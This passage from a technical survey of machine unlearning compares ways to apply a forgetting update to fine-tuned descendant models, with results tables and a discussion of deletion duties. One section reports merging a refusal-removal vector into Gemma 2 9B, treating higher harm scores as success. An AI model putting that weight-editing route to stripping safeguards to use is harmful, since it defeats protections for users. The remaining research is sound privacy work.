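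The rule may also work less well on a language model that has already memorised the forget set. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) warns that further fine-tuning on familiar text may barely move the weights. The signs of such small changes could depend more on the training run than on the text, and requiring the signs to agree across all runs would then discard most of the vector.

Tang and colleagues later found that the merged vector had little advantage over ordinary negation. They removed groups of classes from CIFAR-100 classifiers that started from pre-trained weights. Negating a single vector left accuracy at 2.27 per cent on the forgotten classes and 72.81 per cent on held-out test images. With the merged vector, the figures were 3.43 per cent and 73.52 per cent.

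### Several forgetting updates for one model

Deletion requests arrive over time, so a developer may publish a series of updates. A later update may weaken the forgetting achieved by an earlier one. *CATA* computes every update from the same original base and combines them using the sign vote and averaging from TIES.

Its main comparison removed five ImageNet classes from CLIP, one after another. The table shows accuracy after the fifth request, in per cent.

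| Method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64 | 24 | 32 | 22 | 90 | 59.36 |
| Simple averaging | 16 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 34 | 57.75 |
| Sign vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 54.33 |

In this comparison, the sign vote protected forgetting better than simple averaging did, but accuracy on the retained classes was 3.4 points lower. With simple averaging, the model completely forgot the first class after the first request, then recovered some of it. The sign vote prevented that recovery.

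*CATA* attributes the recovery to conflicting signs, but dilution could also explain it. If the average divides by the number of requests, each update has a fifth of its original strength after the fifth request. Retained accuracy under simple averaging rose after every request, from 55.84 to 57.75 per cent, as one would expect if the updates were getting weaker. The sign vote leaves zeros and opposing entries out of its average, so an entry supplied by only one update keeps its full size. Simply adding the five updates would have been a better control.

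This experiment did not include a descendant model. An owner could add the combined update to one, but the vote would have resolved only the conflicts among the deletions.

Xu and colleagues used TIES to merge two updates for the same request, the over-forgetting and under-forgetting adapters mentioned earlier. They trained both with the same objective but different settings. In the table, the task score combines forgetting and retention. The attack column shows how well an attacker can tell forgotten texts from texts the model has never seen, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

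| Model | Task score | Attack | General knowledge (MMLU) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot too much | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Forgot too little | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Merged with TIES | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.480 | 0.806 |

A value near zero is also a failure, because an attacker can identify forgotten texts by the unusually low probability the model assigns them. TIES produced a model between the two extremes, which accounts for most of its higher overall score. Trimming small entries without a sign vote scored only 0.558, so the vote and the selective averaging probably helped.

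The balance didn't carry over to the organisers' unpublished data. The merged model's task score was still 0.944 there, but its score for resisting the attack was 0.048 out of 1, compared with 0.997 on the local data. Its score on 50 simple general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, also fell from 0.88 to 0.35, and it often answered by repeating the digit 6. TIES can therefore moderate an update that is too strong, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to protect a descendant's skill.

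### Weighting each parameter

A sign conflict matters more at a weight that the task needs than at one it hardly uses. The main method of Cai and colleagues uses gradients to estimate this need. Let f be the absolute gradient of the loss on the forget set for one parameter, and r the absolute gradient on the retained data. They multiply that parameter's entry in the removal vector by

w = f/(f + r)

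with a small constant to avoid division by zero. A second version squares both gradients first. If f is three times r, the two versions keep 75 and 90 per cent of the entry. If r is three times f, they keep 25 and 10 per cent. Neither version looks at the sign of the gradient or at τ.

The table averages their results over removing 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. *Extraction strength* measures how much of an answer the model can reproduce word for word, so it should be low for forgotten authors and high for retained ones. The reference model learned only the retained authors.

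| Method | 1B: forgotten | 1B: retained | 1B: utility | 3B: forgotten | 3B: retained | 3B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 | 0.899 | 0.884 | 0.666 |
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 | 0.066 | 0.887 | 0.657 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.612 |
| Weighted by gradient | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 | 0.082 | 0.563 | 0.664 |
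| Weighted by squared gradient | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.092 | 0.613 | 0.665 |

As in the experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, the loss of recall of the retained authors roughly measures damage. Plain subtraction destroyed most of the models' recall of those authors. The weights restored some of it but slightly weakened forgetting, and the 1-billion-parameter model still recovered only about half of the reference value.

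Part of this improvement may come from making the update smaller. If forget and retain gradients are similar in size, the weights average about one half, so the method also scales the update down. Cai and colleagues tried a softmax version, w = exp(f)/(exp(f) + exp(r)), which also performed well. When gradients are far below 1, as they probably are for individual parameters in a model this large, that formula gives every parameter a weight close to one half, which is nearly the same as setting s = 0.5. Their two main versions outperformed the softmax version, so choosing between parameters probably helps too.

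The developer and the descendant's owner can split the calculation. The developer could publish f alongside u, much as Liu and colleagues have developers share Fisher values, and the owner could compute r on the descendant's own training data. Cai and colleagues found that computing gradients from a fifth of the samples worked almost as well as using all of them. It also made little difference whether they took the gradients at the original or the fine-tuned model, so a developer could compute f once for all descendants. But that result comes from short fine-tuning runs and may not hold for a descendant that has moved further from the base.

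### Weighting whole layers

Chen and colleagues make the choice layer by layer, using only the models' weights. They start from a base model without instruction training, an instruction-trained version of it, and a further version fine-tuned on the behaviour to be removed. For each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between the change from the base model to the instruction-trained version and the change from the base model to the fine-tuned one. They treat a layer with high similarity as mostly serving general instruction-following, and shrink or drop the removal vector there. One variant of the method scales the vector in each layer by the layer's similarity rank. The variant for forgetting drops the vector in every layer whose similarity is at least 0.95.

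Size largely determines which layers pass that threshold. The fine-tuned model's change is the instruction change plus the removal vector. If these two are nearly orthogonal and the removal vector is r times as long, the similarity is

1/√(1 + r²)

This falls below 0.95 only when r exceeds about 0.33. The rule therefore mostly keeps layers where the unwanted fine-tuning was large compared with the instruction training, so it is a kind of trimming by layer.

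In the test on five language-specific descendants described earlier, this rule reduced harmful answers the most, but the methods were also applied at different strengths. Chen and colleagues applied their own vector at full strength, plain subtraction and DARE at 0.8, and Safety Arithmetic at between 0.3 and 0.5. They say that harm scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell below 2 in every language, but they also report a German score of 2.57, down from 3.60.

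They left TIES out of that test but included it when they merged the refusal and mathematics changes on Gemma 2 9B. The goal here is to remove refusals, so a higher harm score means the removal worked better.

| Method | Both at strength 1: harm score | Both at strength 1: GSM8K (%) | Removal at 1.5, skill at 0.5: harm score | Removal at 1.5, skill at 0.5: GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 3.98 | 73.8 | 3.71 | 82.1 |
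| DARE | 3.94 | 74.4 | 3.80 | 81.4 |
| TIES | 3.36 | 74.8 | 3.33 | 81.1 |
| Layer weights | 2.29 | 81.6 | 3.89 | 84.1 |

At equal strength, layer weighting protected mathematics but lost much of the removal. With a stronger removal and a weaker skill change, it gave the best results on both. TIES weakened the removal in both settings and improved mathematics by at most one point. On Llama 3 8B, with both changes at half strength, layer weighting increased the harm score from 3.63 to 3.77 but lowered mathematics from 80.9 to 78.5 per cent, so which side loses out also depends on the model. The weights also applied to the skill change, whereas a descendant's owner would normally leave τ unchanged.

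### Projecting the update away from the task

The input directions that a task uses show more directly what a weight change will damage. Tang and colleagues collect the activations that enter each layer on forget data and on retained data, and find the main directions in each set. They then estimate the part of the trained model's weight change that acts on the forget directions and subtract it, after shrinking it where the two sets of directions overlap. At the solution of their equations, each forget direction keeps a share

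1/(1 + γ + λσ²)

of its original size. Here σ runs from 0 for a direction that retained data don't use to 1 for one that lies wholly within the retained directions. λ sets the protection of retained data and γ limits the overall size. With γ = 0 and λ = 9, a private forget direction keeps everything, a direction with σ = 0.5 keeps 31 per cent, and a fully shared one keeps 10 per cent.

They compared this with ordinary negation and with an earlier method that projects the weights away from the forget directions outright. The classifiers started from pre-trained weights. The closeness score equals 1 if a model matches the retrained one on forgotten, retained and test images.

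| Method | CIFAR-100: forgotten (%) | CIFAR-100: test (%) | CIFAR-100: closeness | TinyImageNet: forgotten (%) | TinyImageNet: test (%) | TinyImageNet: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 80.52 | 1 | 0 | 74.46 | 1 |
| Negated vector | 2.27 | 72.81 | 0.858 | 0.26 | 62.57 | 0.789 |
| Outright projection | 0.32 | 77.62 | 0.962 | 1.90 | 63.91 | 0.819 |
| Shrinking shared directions | 0.11 | 79.31 | 0.985 | 0.68 | 72.07 | 0.964 |

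Tang and colleagues found that the penalty on shared directions accounts for almost all the improvement over a plain projection. A preliminary test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was less decisive. On TOFU, their method reached a forget quality of 0.13 and a utility of 0.630, compared with 0.09 and 0.633 for RMU.

All these edits go back into the model that learned the forget set. To apply the idea to a descendant, the owner could start from the published update instead. Let U be its matrix at one layer, and let P be the projection onto the input directions that the descendant's task uses there. The matrix V that minimises ‖V − U‖² + λ‖VP‖² is

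V = U − λ/(1 + λ)·UP

For an input that lies wholly in the task directions, V has only 1/(1 + λ) of U's effect. A very large λ removes that effect entirely, as in the last row of the three-weight example. This needs no forget data, so the owner could do it alone. But V also has less effect on forget inputs to the extent that they lie in the same directions, and without forget data the owner can't tell how much forgetting is lost.

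Projection could remove much more of an update in some layers than in others. In a CIFAR-100 classifier, the average overlap between forget directions and retained ones fell from 0.8–1.0 in the early layers to 0.4–0.6 in the last block. At an overlap of σ, an outright projection leaves √(1 − σ²) of a direction's length, or 44 per cent at 0.9 and 87 per cent at 0.5. Skipping most of the early layers kept the forgetting and improved accuracy on other images by 2 to 5 points. Layers in language models may have different roles, but if the same pattern holds there, projection could remove much of the effect of an update like the one McKinney and colleagues confined to layers 3 to 6.

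### Using the sign of the gradient

Cai and colleagues also found that most of the 30 largest entries in one of their removal vectors pushed the weights in the direction that raises the loss on retained authors. An owner could therefore compute the gradient g of the task loss at the descendant and set uᵢ to zero wherever uᵢgᵢ is positive. To first order, no remaining entry would raise the task loss.

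This rule protects the skill more than the forgetting, and it works best when fine-tuning stopped early. Near a minimum, the gradient g is close to zero, so its signs depend mainly on which examples the owner sampled. The rule would then drop roughly half the entries almost at random. That would weaken the forgetting without targeting the damage to the skill, which near a minimum comes from the curvature of the loss.

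The same test can protect forgetting if the gradient is computed on the forget set. A developer with access to the descendant could keep only the entries of the forgetting update that raise the descendant's loss on that set. This would remove any entries that help the base model forget but have the opposite effect after fine-tuning. The test would not protect the skill, and like the other sign test, it ignores how entries act together.

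### The choice that a deletion duty forces

These rules also differ in what the developer and the owner would have to share. The last column gives the likely result for a descendant, partly inferred from the related tests.

| Rule | Data it needs | Closest test described here | What tends to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale u | Forget and task tests, to choose s | Fine-tuned models, with safety corrections or a forget set learned in fine-tuning | Forgetting if s is low, skill if it is high |
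| Agreement between runs | Forget set | Original and trained image models | Unknown, because τ plays no part |
| Sign vote across deletions | Every forget set | Original CLIP | Some retained accuracy |
| TIES merge of two updates | Forget and retain sets | One language model | Forgetting in the stronger update |
| Parameter weights | Forget and task gradients | Models that learned the forget set in fine-tuning | A little forgetting |
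| Layer weights | None beyond model weights | Five descendants, with a harmful behaviour as target | Depends on the strengths |
| Projection | Task inputs, and forget inputs in the original method | Models that had learned the forget set | Forgetting where inputs overlap |

If an owner adds u voluntarily, a compromise between skill and forgetting may be reasonable. If the owner has a duty to delete, better skill can't make up for incomplete forgetting, since a better contract model doesn't compensate the publisher whose textbook it still recalls. The owner and the developer should first agree on the highest acceptable recall, ideally close to that of the retrained reference, and then choose the combination that gives the best skill without exceeding it.

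Suppose the limit on recall in the law-firm case is 35 per cent. Plain addition gives 75 per cent contract skill and 31 per cent recall. A rule that keeps τ at every conflict might raise skill to 81 per cent but leave recall at 52 per cent. The merged model would then look better on the firm's own tests but fail the deletion requirement. Such a rule protects the skill by cancelling part of the forgetting update, so the developer's earlier test on the unlearned base doesn't show whether the merged model complies.

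Someone therefore has to measure forgetting again after the merge. The developer could do this by questioning the merged model, without giving the owner the forget set. With 100 questions, a measured recall of 31 per cent has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so it doesn't firmly establish that recall is below 35 per cent. If the parties try several rules and keep the best, they need fresh questions for the final check, because the best rule may have scored well on the first set by chance.

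The test questions should match what the duty to delete covers. Tang and colleagues used their method to forget half the images in each of several tree classes. It lowered accuracy on both halves alike because it removes what the forget samples have in common. When they chose random images from those classes instead, the method changed almost nothing. An attempt to delete particular records could fail in either way, so the test needs questions about those records and about similar ones that the owner may keep.
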